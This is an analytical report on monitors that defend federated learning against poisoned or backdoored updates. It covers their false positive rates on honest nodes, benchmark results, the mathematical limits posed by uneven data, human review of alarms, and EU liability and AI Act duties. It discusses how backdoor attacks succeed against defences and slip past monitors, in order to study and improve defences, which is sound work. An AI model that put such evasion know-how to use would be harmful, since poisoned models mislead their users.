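All the nodes were honest, but FLAME flagged 43 per cent of them as malicious, FLDetector 35 per cent, FLTrust 18 per cent and DeepSight none. DeepSight infers information about the nodes' training data from their models and compares it across nodes. Zhang and colleagues say that DeepSight addresses the problem of defences that remove honest models.

Dou and colleagues repeated the test on four other image datasets. One of them, FEMNIST, contains handwritten characters, and the differences between its 300 nodes are natural instead of the result of the researchers' own division. The table gives the share of honest nodes that each monitor flagged:

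| Monitor | CIFAR-10 | FEMNIST | Range over all five datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | 43% | 39% | 35–44% |
| FLDetector | 35% | 37% | 32–48% |
| FLTrust | 18% | 11% | 11–25% |
| DeepSight | 0% | 7% | 0–8% |

The other three rivals flagged between 3 and 26 per cent of the honest nodes. These figures come from Dou and colleagues, who were comparing rivals with their own method, SafeFL, and had less reason to find the best settings for FLAME. SafeFL also did badly when Lesaignoux and colleagues tested it as a rival. The results are good evidence that a published monitor can flag a third or more of the honest nodes, but FLAME might do better if its designers chose the settings. DeepSight's low rates are more convincing, because Dou and colleagues had nothing to gain from making a rival look good.

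Each flag in this test excluded a node for one round. Dou and colleagues chose not to remove flagged nodes permanently, partly because that could exclude honest ones. The published rates are averages over all rounds, so they don't show whether FLAME wrongly excluded different nodes in different rounds or the same 43 nodes in every round.

### Errors in the published error rates

The results with attacks are harder to use. Dou and colleagues made 30 per cent of the nodes malicious, so the three figures they report for each monitor should satisfy

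share classified correctly = 1 − 0.7 · FPR − 0.3 · FNR

where FPR is the false positive rate and FNR the false negative rate. For FLAME on CIFAR-10, under an attack that aims at general damage, the table lists an FPR of 9 per cent, an FNR of 28 per cent and 78 per cent of nodes classified correctly. The formula gives 85 per cent. With the two error rates interchanged, it gives 78.

On another dataset, FLDetector is listed with an FPR of 100 per cent, an FNR of zero and 70 per cent of nodes classified correctly. These figures conflict, because a monitor that flagged every node would classify only 30 per cent correctly, while one that flagged none would reach 70 per cent. Most of the table is consistent only if the FPR and FNR columns are swapped, so the headings are probably reversed. If so, FLAME flagged 28 per cent of the honest nodes in the first example and missed 9 per cent of the malicious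 ones.

That correction doesn't explain the figures for SafeFL's median variant. The variant flags half of the nodes by rule, so it can classify at most 80 per cent correctly here, yet the table lists 89 to 95 per cent on CIFAR-10. The competing methods' results without an attack are the most reliable part of the comparison, because they involve only one kind of error.

### A larger benchmark, with uneven data

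Zhang and colleagues' FLPoison benchmark tests 15 attacks against 17 defences, which include both monitors and robust aggregation rules. It uses two image datasets, two ways of training and two levels of unevenness in the data, for a total of 2,040 settings.

The change from IID to non-IID data had the largest consequences. The next table shows how accurately the finished models read handwritten digits, averaged over the attacks that alter updates, most of which aim at general damage. In the first two columns of results, the nodes reported after every training step, and in the last two they took several steps per round:

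| Defence | One step, IID | One step, non-IID | Several steps, IID | Several steps, non-IID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain averaging) | 71.2% | 47.0% | 75.1% | 56.5% |
| MultiKrum | 70.3% | 46.0% | 65.5% | 47.0% |
| Median | 91.9% | 52.3% | 85.9% | 59.7% |
| DeepSight | 80.1% | 35.8% | 82.0% | 67.2% |
| FLAME | 94.4% | 55.0% | 85.9% | 70.9% |
| FoolsGold | 85.1% | 81.1% | 73.4% | 41.5% |
| FLTrust | 95.4% | 88.3% | 93.3% | 90.8% |

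Uneven data alone explain little of the fall in the one-step columns. With no attack, they lowered the average accuracy over all the defences only from 96.9 to 93.7 per cent, whereas FLAME's accuracy fell by 39 points under attack. DeepSight did worse than plain averaging in the one-step, non-IID setting.

FoolsGold is based on the assumption that honest nodes differ. It lost only 4 points with one step per round but 32 with several, so this assumption alone doesn't guarantee good results on uneven data. FLTrust held up best, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the coordinator's own clean data, which came from the same distribution as the nodes' data.

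The size of the effect also depends on the task. On the CIFAR-10 photographs with several steps per round, FLAME fell from 75.3 to 68.0 per cent, while MultiKrum fell only from 73.6 to 71.5 per cent.

Backdoors and other attacks through false training data succeeded more often against several defences when data were uneven (non-IID). In the one-step tests on digits, their average success rate rose from 12 to 30 per cent against FLAME, from 12 to 39 per cent against Krum and from 13 to 68 per cent against Auror. Against FLTrust it stayed at 20 per cent. Zhang and colleagues conclude that almost no robust defence exists for non-IID data, which is a little too strong given the FLTrust result but fits the rest of the table.

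FLPoison measures the model's accuracy and the attack's success, but not which nodes a monitor flagged. FLAME's 55.0 per cent could therefore result from letting malicious nodes through, excluding honest ones, or both. A stricter threshold would let fewer malicious nodes through but exclude more honest ones.

A model's accuracy is a poor guide to how often its monitor flags honest nodes. In Dou and colleagues' test without an attack, DeepSight flagged no honest nodes on CIFAR-10 and its model reached 75 per cent accuracy, while FLTrust flagged 18 per cent of the nodes and its model reached 81 per cent. Part of the difference in accuracy may come from other steps in the methods, such as rescaling updates. Average accuracy also hides harm to small groups. If one test case in a hundred concerns a rare disease, excluding the only hospital that treats it can lower the model's accuracy by at most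 one percentage point, even if the model then gets every such case wrong.

Published tests cover only some of the ways that real nodes differ from one another. Lyu and colleagues distinguish five, including nodes that hold only a few classes, nodes with noisier data and nodes with very different amounts of data. They list eleven earlier defences, of which the designers had tested seven on one kind of difference and four on two. Attackers who know how a monitor works also do better against it, so tests without such attackers tend to make a monitor look safer than it is.

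### Hospitals instead of simulated nodes

*Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (2026) examines robust aggregation on data that real hospitals collected separately. It notes that standard tests divide a benchmark dataset among 20 to 100 artificial nodes, while medical groups may have only a few members. Some rules can't run in groups that small, such as Krum in a group of four hospitals.

Small groups also tend to have one dominant member. A coordinator may weight hospitals by their number of patients, because this makes the model more accurate when everyone is honest. The protection then depends on shares of data instead of the number of nodes. Suppose one hospital has 6,000 patients and four others have 1,000 each. The first holds 60 per cent of the weight, so the weighted median is always that hospital's update. The other four have no influence, and the median offers no protection if the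 large hospital is malicious. Giving every hospital the same weight avoids this, but then the largest source of data has only a fifth of the weight, and the rule may treat its update as an outlier.

The paper also examines how much of the damage from a malicious hospital comes from losing its honest data. Suppose a model reaches 90 per cent accuracy when every hospital takes part honestly, 80 per cent when the largest one attacks, and 83 per cent when the largest one does not take part. Seven of the ten points lost in the attack come from the absence of that hospital's honest data, so no monitor could recover them by excluding the attacker. The group would lose the same seven points if a monitor excluded that hospital by mistake.

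### Why rare data look like an attack

A monitor that compares updates measures each one against the usual variation among honest nodes. Suppose the honest updates for one parameter have a standard deviation of 0.1 and a malicious node sends a value 1.0 away from their mean. That value is ten standard deviations out, where almost no honest node would be. If the nodes' data were more varied, the standard deviation might be 0.5, and the same value would be only two standard deviations out. If the honest values follow a normal distribution, about 5 per cent of honest nodes lie at least that far from the mean, so a threshold low enough to catch the attacker will also flag them.

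The 5 per cent of honest nodes that the monitor wrongly flags are those with the most unusual data, not a random sample, and a single false positive rate hides this. Suppose 40 of 1,000 honest nodes serve people with a rare condition, and a monitor flags all 40 of them along with 10 of the other 960. Its false positive rate is 5 per cent overall, but 100 per cent for the nodes with rare data and about 1 per cent for the rest.

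Exclusion can also make a node look more suspicious. As training proceeds, the model fits the included nodes' data better, and their updates shrink. The model still fits the excluded hospital's data poorly, so the hospital's updates stay large. If the other nodes' updates shrink from 1.0 to 0.1 while the hospital's stay at 1.0, the hospital's updates become ten times as large as the others', even though its data and behaviour haven't changed.

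### Evidence of harm to unusual nodes

Defences can misclassify underrepresented nodes as adversaries, according to an early report by Touat and Bouchenak (2023), cited in *Fairness in Federated Learning* (Taik, Chehbouni and Farnadi, 2025). *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2024), a study of a robust aggregation method, says in its social impact statement that filtering out outliers may discard minority perspectives and that there is a fundamental trade-off between inclusivity and robustness. *Can Private Machine Learning Be Fair?* (2025) reports that three robust training methods can introduce unfairness.

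The size of the risk is hard to estimate because realistic tests are scarce. Taik and colleagues reviewed 121 papers on fairness and bias in federated learning and found that fewer than 10 per cent evaluated their methods on data from the intended field of use. Most divided standard datasets among artificial nodes. Taik and colleagues also criticise definitions of fairness that confuse protecting the system with protecting its users. Excluding a hospital, for example, may protect a model's average accuracy but leave that hospital's patients with a model that works badly for them.

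Tory, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy, Robustness, and Fairness Trade-offs in Federated Intrusion Detection*, provide some numbers, though for rare kinds of data and not for excluded nodes. Ten simulated nodes trained a model to recognise break-in attempts in records of network traffic. The nodes added random noise to protect privacy, and the coordinator combined their updates with the median. Tory and colleagues then compared how often the model detected each of nine kinds of attack on computer networks:

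| Privacy noise | Overall F1 score | Lowest detection rate divided by highest |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| Strongest | 0.74 | 0.21 |

With the strongest noise, the model detected 52.5 per cent of the 80 examples of one rare kind. It detected one of the five examples of another kind, computer worms, so a single further detection would have doubled the rate from 20 to 40 per cent. With moderate noise, it detected 80 to 100 per cent of the worms.

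Privacy noise appears to be the main cause, because the two rare kinds did about as badly without malicious nodes as with them. Tory and colleagues used the median throughout these tests and didn't compare it with plain averaging, so we can't tell how much the median contributed. They expect the harm to be greater when only a few nodes hold the rare examples. This is plausible, because a median largely ignores a signal that only one or two of ten nodes send, but they didn't test it, as they gave all the nodes similar data.

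In the first attempt, with a poorly chosen step size, the F1 score under the strongest noise was 0.007, and the model detected almost none of the rare kinds of attack. Adjusting the step size raised the score to 0.74. The step size was therefore responsible for most of the failure, but anyone who had stopped after the first attempt would have blamed the conflict between privacy and robustness.

### A limit that better monitors can't remove

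Some of this error is mathematically unavoidable. *ProDiGy* (2025) explains that differences between nodes' data make malicious updates increasingly hard to distinguish from honest ones.

Suppose 100 hospitals train a model with one parameter. Ninety send 0 and ten send 1, and the coordinator knows that ten of the hospitals are malicious. There are at least two possible explanations:

- The ten that sent 1 are malicious. The honest average is 0.
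- The ten that sent 1 are honest and have unusual patients, while ten of the others did no training and sent 0. The honest average is 10/90, or about 0.111.

The coordinator receives the same numbers in both cases, so it must give the same answer. An answer of 0.056, halfway between the two correct values, is wrong by 0.056 in either case, and any other answer is further off in one of them. A monitor that flags the ten hospitals that sent 1 classifies all 100 correctly in the first case, but in the second it flags ten honest hospitals and misses every malicious one.

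The unavoidable error grows with the share of malicious nodes and with the differences among honest ones. Write d for the malicious share and z² for the spread of the honest updates, measured as their mean squared distance from their own average. The argument above gives

smallest squared error that any method can guarantee ≥ d / (4(1 − 2d)) · z²

For small d, this is about a quarter of d · z², so no method can guarantee a squared error below the order of d · z². In the example, d is 0.1 and z² is 0.099 in the second case, which gives 0.0031, the square of 0.056.

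The limit is higher if the coordinator must be exactly right whenever all honest nodes agree. It then has to answer 0 in the first case, because the honest nodes agree there, and its squared error in the second case becomes four times as large, or 0.125 times the spread. *Byzantine Machine Learning* gives the same limit for 100 nodes, 10 of them malicious.

The coordinator needs information from outside the updates, such as clean test data that include the rare disease. More examples per hospital would reduce the random error in each update, but they would not help, because the hospitals' patients would still differ. Watching for more rounds would not help either if all the hospitals kept behaving in the same way.

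The limit matters most in small, varied groups. If one hospital in ten is malicious, d is 0.1. For phones, Shejwalkar and colleagues consider a malicious share of 0.1 per cent practical, and at that share the formula gives only about 0.00025 times the spread.

### Remedies and what they cost

*BOBA* (2022) is a robust method for nodes that hold different mixes of classes. Its tests include runs without malicious nodes, to check that the method doesn't distort the result. It requires the coordinator to hold a small dataset, with 20 examples per class for images and 30 for news articles. Ten classes of images would need 200 labelled examples, which, like FLTrust's root dataset, may be hard to collect for rare diseases.

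GeminiGuard, the method of Lyu and colleagues, also needs a small dataset. In one test on CIFAR-10 where each node had only a few classes, a backdoor succeeded in 0.18 per cent of cases under GeminiGuard and in more than 10 per cent under the other defences. The attack success rate doesn't measure how many honest nodes the monitor wrongly excluded. *ProDiGy* scores updates by both their closeness to others and their dissimilarity. In its reported tests, it produced useful models in settings where leading robust rules failed, but this result also measures the model's performance rather than the treatment of individual nodes.

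Another approach is to reduce a suspicious node's weight without ever excluding it. Trivedi, Kaaniche and colleagues (2026), in *Fairis*, designed such a rule for banks that train a credit model together. The attacker they have in mind wants the model to treat groups of people unequally while its overall accuracy stays high. Each bank reports a score F between 0 and 1, which measures how much less often its model recognises a positive case in one group than in another. A score of 0 means no gap. The bank's weight is

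weight of bank k = (η − Fₖ) / Σⱼ (η − Fⱼ)

where the operator sets η slightly above 1. Since F can't exceed 1, every weight is positive. Suppose three banks have scores of 0.85, 0.22 and 0.22. With η = 1.01, the first has 9 per cent of the weight and the others 45 per cent each. With η = 1.32, the first has 18 per cent. A separate limit on the length of updates then bounds how far any bank can move the model.

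On a dataset of Taiwanese borrowers, Fairis gave the attacker 41 to 54 per cent less weight than did a control that ignored how much data each bank had. On the same dataset, an earlier rule, FairFed, reduced one bank's weight to zero, so its customers' data did not contribute to the model.

In Fairis, the banks compute their own scores on private data, and Trivedi and colleagues assume that the banks report them honestly. A malicious bank that reported 0 would keep a high weight. Proving that a score is correct would require additional cryptography, which their design does not include. The method gives no protection when the honest banks' scores are already as bad as the attacker's, and no rule in their tests was best throughout on ordinary non-IID data. An honest bank whose data produce a large gap also loses weight, and with a score of 0.85 it would keep the same 9 per cent as an attacker.

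## What people still have to decide

Every monitor leaves some choices to people. In Fairis, for example, the operator sets η, which controls how much weight a suspicious bank keeps. The formula can't determine the right value, because that depends on how much harm a malicious bank could do and how much the bank's customers would lose if it turned out to be honest.

### Which mistake is worse

Taik and colleagues want designers to ask whether excluding an honest node would cost more than missing a malicious one. A wrongly flagged node, they point out, may lose its reputation, its payment and its place in later projects. An operator can at least put rough numbers on the two mistakes. Write p for the probability that a flagged node is malicious, W for the cost of wrongly acting against an honest node and M for the cost of failing to act against a malicious one. Acting is cheaper on average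 if

p · M > (1 − p) · W, or equivalently p > W / (W + M)

If letting a harmful update through does nine times as much harm as ignoring an honest one, the coordinator should ignore an update whenever p, the estimated probability that the node is malicious, is above 10 per cent. If a wrongful ban does nine times as much harm as leaving a malicious node in the group, the operator should ban only when p is above 90 per cent. Each sanction therefore needs its own threshold, and choosing the thresholds means deciding whose losses count. Patients at the hospital with the rare disease would suffer most of the harm from a wrongful ban, but engineers can set the threshold without consulting them.

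The operator has to estimate how many nodes are malicious, because the monitor's score alone doesn't give the probability that a flagged node is malicious. With a false positive rate of 1 per cent and a false negative rate of 10 per cent, that probability is about 48 per cent if 10 of 1,000 nodes are malicious, and about 15 per cent if only 2 are. In this example, both probabilities are high enough to justify ignoring the node's update but too low to justify banning the node, so the operator would make the same decision with either estimate.

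### One alarm among 20 hospitals

Suppose 20 hospitals train a model to find lung disease on X-ray images, running one training round a day. The monitor applies Iglewicz and Hoaglin's median-based score to the length of each update, and the coordinator ignores any update that scores above 3.5. On day 41, hospital 14's update scores 9. The coordinator leaves it out, and an alarm goes to a reviewer, a data scientist who works for the consortium.

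She can compare the update's length and direction with those of the others, and she has the hospital's earlier scores. They stayed below 1.5 until day 38, then rose to 2.8 on day 39 and 3.2 on day 40. She may not see the images, diagnoses or patients' records.

For security alarms, Kersten, Beelen and colleagues, in *A Field Study to Uncover and a Tool to Support the Alert*, describe an order of investigation that she could borrow. In an earlier test of theirs, following it raised analysts' odds of classifying an alarm correctly by 167 per cent. For an analyst who would otherwise be right 60 per cent of the time, that would mean 80 per cent. Applied to hospital 14, the order looks like this:

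1. Is the alarm relevant? She checks that the hospital ran the current training program, and it did.
2. Are there related alarms? No other hospital's score rose, so a fault at the coordinator is unlikely. The sudden rise at hospital 14 also counts against a lasting difference in its patients.
3. What is the context? She calls the hospital's data manager, who tells her that a new X-ray machine went into use on day 39.
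4. What evidence is there of an attack? She asks the hospital to repeat the training without the new machine's images. The resulting update scores 1.1.

The new images are evidently the cause, but somebody could have falsified them. The reviewer can't look at a patient's X-ray, so an engineer at the hospital X-rays a phantom, a test object that stands in for a patient, and sends her the picture, which is far too dark. The engineer corrects a setting, and the hospital's next updates score normally during a probation period. The reviewer then records the node as faulty and readmits it.

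She still has to decide what to do about the model, because the updates from days 39 and 40 scored below the cut-off and went into it. If the engineer finds the fault on day 45, returning to the version from day 38 would discard a week of work by 19 sound hospitals to remove two bad updates. She could instead ask all the hospitals to compare the two versions on their own test images, and keep the later one if it is at least as accurate everywhere. This comparison is reasonable after a fault but much weaker after a suspected backdoor, which ordinary test images may not reveal, so she would then have more reason to return to the day 38 version.

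If hospital 14's scores had been high from the first day, she would have asked its doctors about their patients. The hospital might have refused to give exact numbers for a rare disease, since a count of two or three could identify people. She would then have had to trust the hospital's account or ask an independent doctor to inspect the records on site. If repeating the training on the same data had produced an update quite different from the hospital's, she would have suspected that someone had altered it, though that could have been an intruder in the hospital's network rather than the hospital itself.

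Stronger privacy protection would give the person investigating faults less information. With secure aggregation, she would see results only for groups of hospitals. With VeilFL, she would not know which hospital to call until the number of faults reached the limit for revealing its name.

### Forty hours of review a day

With 20 hospitals, one round a day and a false positive rate of 1 per cent, a false alarm occurs about every five days, so the reviewer can spend a day on each. At the same rate, a system with 1,000 nodes and one round an hour produces up to 1,000 × 24 × 0.01 = 240 false alarms a day. It reaches that maximum if all the nodes are honest and take part in every round. Reviewing 240 alarms at ten minutes each takes 40 hours, which is a full day's work for five people.

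Ten minutes is a fair guess for how long a reviewer needs to check a simple alarm by hand. Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, asked three analysts who watch a university's network for break-ins how long such checks took them. The estimates ranged from 8 to 20 minutes for ordinary alarms and up to an hour for a new kind. These analysts could look up logs and device owners themselves, so a reviewer who has to call a hospital and wait for an answer will need longer.

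The load also depends on whom the monitor wrongly flags. If its errors fall at random, about 214 different nodes receive at least one false flag a day. If unusual data cause the errors, the monitor may flag the same ten honest nodes every hour. The table compares three policies, assuming that the coordinator ignores each flagged update without waiting for a review:

| What people review | Errors fall at random | Same ten honest nodes flagged every round |
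|---|---|---|
| Every alarm | 240 reviews, 40 hours a day | The same, or ten cases if the software groups alarms by node |
| A random tenth of the alarms | 24 reviews, 4 hours a day | 24 reviews, 4 hours a day |
| Only nodes facing a ban (three flags in ten rounds) | About one case every four days | Ten cases on the first day |

Sampling is a good way to find out how often the monitor is wrong. One week gives 168 reviewed alarms, enough to estimate precision to within about 8 percentage points if the alarms are independent. But sampling does little for a node that the monitor wrongly flags once, since there is a 90 per cent chance that nobody reviews the alarm. A node that the monitor flags every hour has a 92 per cent chance of being reviewed at least once on the first day.

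Reviewing only proposed bans makes the best use of people's time. In the last column, reviewers with 40 hours could spend four hours on each of the ten nodes instead of ten minutes on each alarm. The drawback is that nobody would learn how accurate single flags are, and these flags make honest nodes lose up to 1 per cent of their work. For a large system, the best approach is probably to review every proposed ban and a small sample of the other alarms.

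People can also start with the riskiest alarms and continue until their time runs out. Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, tested a ranking for this purpose on eight sets of security alarms. Their ranking gives more weight to rare alarms and to alarms from machines with many others. It placed a real alarm above a false one 92 per cent of the time on average, compared with 72 per cent when ranking by severity alone. In shared training, the same rules would put the hospital with the rare disease near the top. This would help the hospital if reviewers treated a high rank as a reason to check it first, but harm it if they treated the rank as a sign of guilt.

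### When most alarms are false

The evidence on how well people supervise alarms comes from computer security, medicine and other fields. None of the studies below tested people who review flagged nodes in shared training.

Security centres receive far more alarms than their staff can read. Yang, Chen and colleagues, in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, analysed 115 million alarms from a centre with nine staff. The centre received 24,000 to 134,000 alarms a day, and checking even 24,000 at ten minutes each would take 4,000 hours. Only 0.01 per cent of the alarms were related to successful attacks, while 49 per cent were benign triggers, which are correct alarms with a legitimate explanation, such as outdated software that an organisation knowingly keeps. The hospital with the rare disease fits this description well. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*,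 interviewed 21 practitioners, who attributed most of their false positives to benign triggers.

*AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, a survey by Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026), reports that analysts cope by suppressing whole classes of alarms or skimming them by severity, which creates blind spots. The survey defines two measures that a training consortium could also record: the share of alarms that nobody decides on, and the drop in analysts' accuracy over a shift.

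*A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) tested the effect of false alarms. Volunteers at a university decided which of 50 alarms about logins from two distant cities to pass on to a senior analyst. Half of the alarms were false for 25 of the volunteers, and 86 per cent were false for another 26. The system with 1,000 nodes would have similar rates, with about 52 per cent of flags false if 10 nodes were malicious and 85 per cent if 2 were.

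| Median result | 50% of alarms false | 86% of alarms false |
|---|---|---|
| Share of true alarms passed on | 83% | 86% |
| Share of passed-on alarms that were true | 80% | 33% |
| Time for the whole task | 13.4 minutes | 18.8 minutes |

Most of the drop in precision from 80 to 33 per cent comes from the higher proportion of false alarms one group received, rather than from worse judgement. If both groups had passed on 83 per cent of the true alarms and 21 per cent of the false ones, their precision would have been 80 and 39 per cent. On average, both groups judged about three quarters of the alarms correctly. The extra time is better evidence that false alarms do harm. Since each session lasted about an hour, the experiment can't show how fatigue builds up over months.

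In earlier experiments that the paper cites, people who couldn't check whether an alarm was correct tended either to obey every alarm or to ignore them all. These results are more worrying for shared training, because a reviewer who can't open a node's data is in much the same position.

### When people trust the monitor too much

People can also rely too much on an automated aid. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research on two errors that result, which are following wrong advice and missing problems that the aid did not flag. A reviewer who sees only flagged nodes is bound to make the second error, however careful she is. At Yang and colleagues' centre, the network alarms could not have revealed 4 of 11 successful attacks. Consortia could reduce the problem by having reviewers check some unflagged nodes too, although if there were only one hidden attacker, a sample of 24 out of 950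 would have a 2.5 per cent chance of including it.

*Trusting the Tool* summarises research in which explanations sometimes increased over-reliance on an automated aid. They reduced it when people could check the aid's answer more easily than they could solve the problem alone. Asking people to decide before they saw the advice also reduced it. *ContextBuddy* (2025) warns that delaying advice may instead make people rely on it too little, especially experienced analysts who distrust AI. Its design shows the evidence for and against each hypothesis and recommends none. For hospital 14, such a display might present two hypotheses, the new X-ray machine and an altered update, without labelling the hospital malicious.

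How much analysts rely on a tool also changes with experience. *A Unified Framework for Human AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (2025) describes analysts who at first verified everything an assistant called CyberAlly suggested, and later intervened only when necessary. The paper treats this as progress because the assistant had proved accurate. But analysts who were becoming over-reliant would also intervene less, so an operator can tell the difference only by continuing to measure the errors.

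Banstola and colleagues recorded how six analysts used an AI assistant in real work on 108 cases between late April and the end of July 2026. The assistant gathered evidence and drafted a report. The analysts used at least part of its text in 91 per cent of cases but agreed with its verdict in only 67 per cent. Local knowledge explains some of the disagreement. The assistant gave an uncertain verdict on 40 alarms, and the analysts closed 26 of them as harmless. Fifteen of the 26 concerned the same kind of network connection. Such connections are ordinary at a university where students run their own devices, but none of the assistant's tools contained that information.

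This is encouraging, because the analysts added something that the software lacked. But nobody investigated the cases a second time, so we don't know whether the analysts were right. They also chose which alarms to give the assistant, and managers had admitted only experienced staff to the trial. Their only changes to its recommended actions were deletions, in 34 cases. Reviewers with the same tendency would correct wrongful exclusions more often than they would catch attackers the monitor had missed.

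### What a display can add

The analysts in that study ran just 1.4 per cent of all cases through the assistant in the first four weeks, when it reported its findings only as text. They knew that a language model can invent a result, and one of them insisted on repeating every lookup. The researchers then added screenshots of the original sources, and the share rose to 48 per cent in the last four weeks of the study. Other changes, such as instructions that analysts wrote for the assistant, probably contributed to the increase.

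Kersten and colleagues watched five junior analysts carry out 400 investigations. The analysts often relied on assumptions and left some relevant evidence unexamined. The researchers then built a support tool and tried it with four other analysts in 36 investigations. On critical alarms, the analysts using the tool gathered more of the relevant information in fewer steps. This result is only a first indication because so few people took part.

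A display for shared training is harder to design. Pan and colleagues can highlight the suspicious words in an agent's message, but a reviewer can't interpret a single number in an update. A chart of each node's scores over time, a comparison with the other nodes and a list of recent equipment or software changes could help her. The closest equivalent of a screenshot would be evidence she can check herself, such as the picture of the phantom or a repeated training run.

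### Acting first or asking first

The main argument for automatic action is speed, because a harmful update takes effect as soon as the coordinator combines it with the others. In the system with 1,000 nodes, ten false alarms per round create 100 minutes of review every hour, so a single reviewer falls 40 minutes further behind each round. If the coordinator needs the reviewer's approval to ignore an update, either training stalls or the coordinator includes the update before the reviewer has read the alarm.

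Alahmadi and colleagues recall that in 2013, new detection software at the US retailer Target raised an alarm about malware meant to steal customers' card data. The software could have deleted the malware automatically, but Target's security staff had switched that function off, and the team that received the alarm did nothing.

The staff's caution was common. According to Alahmadi and colleagues, most security centres avoid automatic decisions that could disrupt the business, because their tools raise so many false alarms. In their survey, 18 of 20 practitioners agreed that automated systems alone can't handle detection and first analysis. These are the opinions of people who do that work for a living, so they are weaker evidence than a test. The centre that Yang and colleagues studied, however, has handled some alarms automatically since 2020, for example by blocking the network address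 concerned.

One way to divide the work is to let the monitor take steps that the operator can undo and leave the rest to people. The next table tries this rule on the main decisions in shared training:

| Decision | Can the operator undo it? | Who decides under the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore one update | Largely, since the node can contribute in the next round | Monitor |
| Ignore a node in round after round | Less and less, as the model develops without its data | Monitor at first, then a person |
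| Withhold a payment | Yes, while the money is still there | Monitor |
| Ban a node | Only in part, since the missed rounds and the damage to its reputation remain | Person |
| Announce that a node is malicious | No | Person |
| Return to an earlier model | Yes, if the operator keeps the later one | Monitor |
| Release the finished model | No, once others have copies | Person |

The rule works for most of these decisions, but not for returning to an earlier model. Although that step is easy to undo, it sets aside every node's work at once, so a person should decide on it too. An operator therefore has to consider how many nodes a decision affects as well as whether it is reversible.

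An automatic exclusion should end after a fixed number of rounds unless a person confirms it, because repeated exclusions can amount to a ban that nobody decided on. For hospital 14, a three-day limit would have left enough time for the call to the data manager.

Accepting a doubtful update is also a decision, and the operator can reverse it only by restoring a saved earlier version of the model. Saving a billion-parameter model every hour takes up 96 gigabytes a day. Without saved versions, a harmful update is harder to undo than a wrongly ignored one, which strengthens the case for acting first.

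Human approval protects honest nodes only if the reviewer sometimes refuses. A reviewer who confirms every ban the monitor proposes only adds delay, even where the law requires a person to oversee the system. The consortium could test for this by including a few invented cases against nodes it knows to be honest and counting how many of those bans the reviewer approves. The experiment with login alarms used a similar check. The researchers added two alarms that told participants which answer to choose, and discarded the results of one person who got them wrong.

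## Who answers for the monitor: law, contracts and appeals

Several bodies of law help determine who bears the loss when a monitor misses an attack or excludes an honest node and no reviewer corrects the mistake in time. In the EU, product liability law protects injured people, the AI Act sets duties for those who sell and use AI systems, and data protection law covers information about individuals. Contracts have to settle most of the questions these laws leave open.

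### Two failures

Suppose again that 20 hospitals train a model to find lung disease on X-ray images. In a missed attack, one hospital's node plants a backdoor and the monitor gives it an ordinary score. A clinic later buys the model, which fails to detect a patient's tumour. In a wrongful exclusion, the monitor flags the hospital whose patients have a rare disease, and the coordinator ignores its updates for the rest of the run. The hospital loses its payment, and the finished model works badly for its patients.

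Each of four parties might be at fault:

| Party | Missed attack | Wrongful exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | Chose a weak monitor or ignored an alarm | Never checked the exclusion or refused to hear the hospital |
| Monitor's supplier | Sold a monitor that misses more attackers than promised | Sold a monitor that flags more honest nodes than promised |
| Node's owner | Attacked, or let an intruder use its computers | Didn't report a change that explained the score |
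| Model's deployer | Ignored the instructions or failed to check results | Used the model on patients for whom nobody had tested it |

The patient's best route to compensation is probably the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which counts software as a product and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. The patient has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury, but not that anyone was careless. The claim is against the manufacturer, which here means the company that sells the model under its own name. That company could then try to recover the money from the attacking hospital. Claiming against the monitor's supplier would be harder. The directive also covers makers of defective components, but a monitor that runs only during training isn't obviously a component of the finished model.

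The excluded hospital can't use the directive because it compensates only individuals. Its claim depends mainly on its agreement with the coordinator, although it might also sue for damage to its reputation if the coordinator publicly called it malicious.

One missed attack doesn't prove that the supplier broke a promise, because a monitor with a guaranteed false negative rate of 10 per cent will miss one malicious node in ten on average. A contract could therefore require a test in which the coordinator adds 20 harmful nodes to a trial run. If the true rate is 10 per cent, the monitor has a 32 per cent chance of missing three or more of them, so three misses would not be good evidence against the supplier. Six would be, because the chance of missing six or more is only about 1 per cent.

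### What the AI Act requires, and when

The EU's AI Act of 2024 places detailed duties on high-risk AI systems. Most of these duties fall on the provider, which develops a system or has it developed and then sells it or puts it into use under its own name. The deployer, which uses the system in its work, has fewer. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules for high-risk systems:

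| Model | Classification | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit scoring, trained by banks | High-risk use listed in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| X-ray diagnosis, trained by hospitals | High-risk under Annex I, if medical device law requires an outside assessment | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Word prediction, trained on phones | Not normally high-risk | None | None |

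Systems on the market before the new date have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards. An X-ray model that goes on sale in July 2028 could therefore be exempt from these rules for years, and it is debatable whether further training would count as such a change. High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

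Three articles of the Act are relevant to the two failures. Article 12 requires a high-risk system to record events automatically over its lifetime. According to Springlex's *Article 12 Record-keeping* (2024), a copy of the original text, the records must help to identify risks, to follow the system after its sale and to monitor its operation. Such a log could show when the X-ray model overlooked the tumour, but it need not show which hospital sent which update two years earlier. The provider's technical documentation must describe the training data and the security measures, but the Act doesn't require a score for every node.

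In its 2024 wording, Article 14 on human oversight requires the provider to design the system so that the people who use it can understand its limits, avoid relying on it too much, override its output and stop it. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" (Springlex, *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems*, 2024). For the X-ray model, this means the doctor who reads its results. The doctor can reject a diagnosis but cannot see that one hospital poisoned the model during training. Neither article requires a person to review the exclusion of a node.

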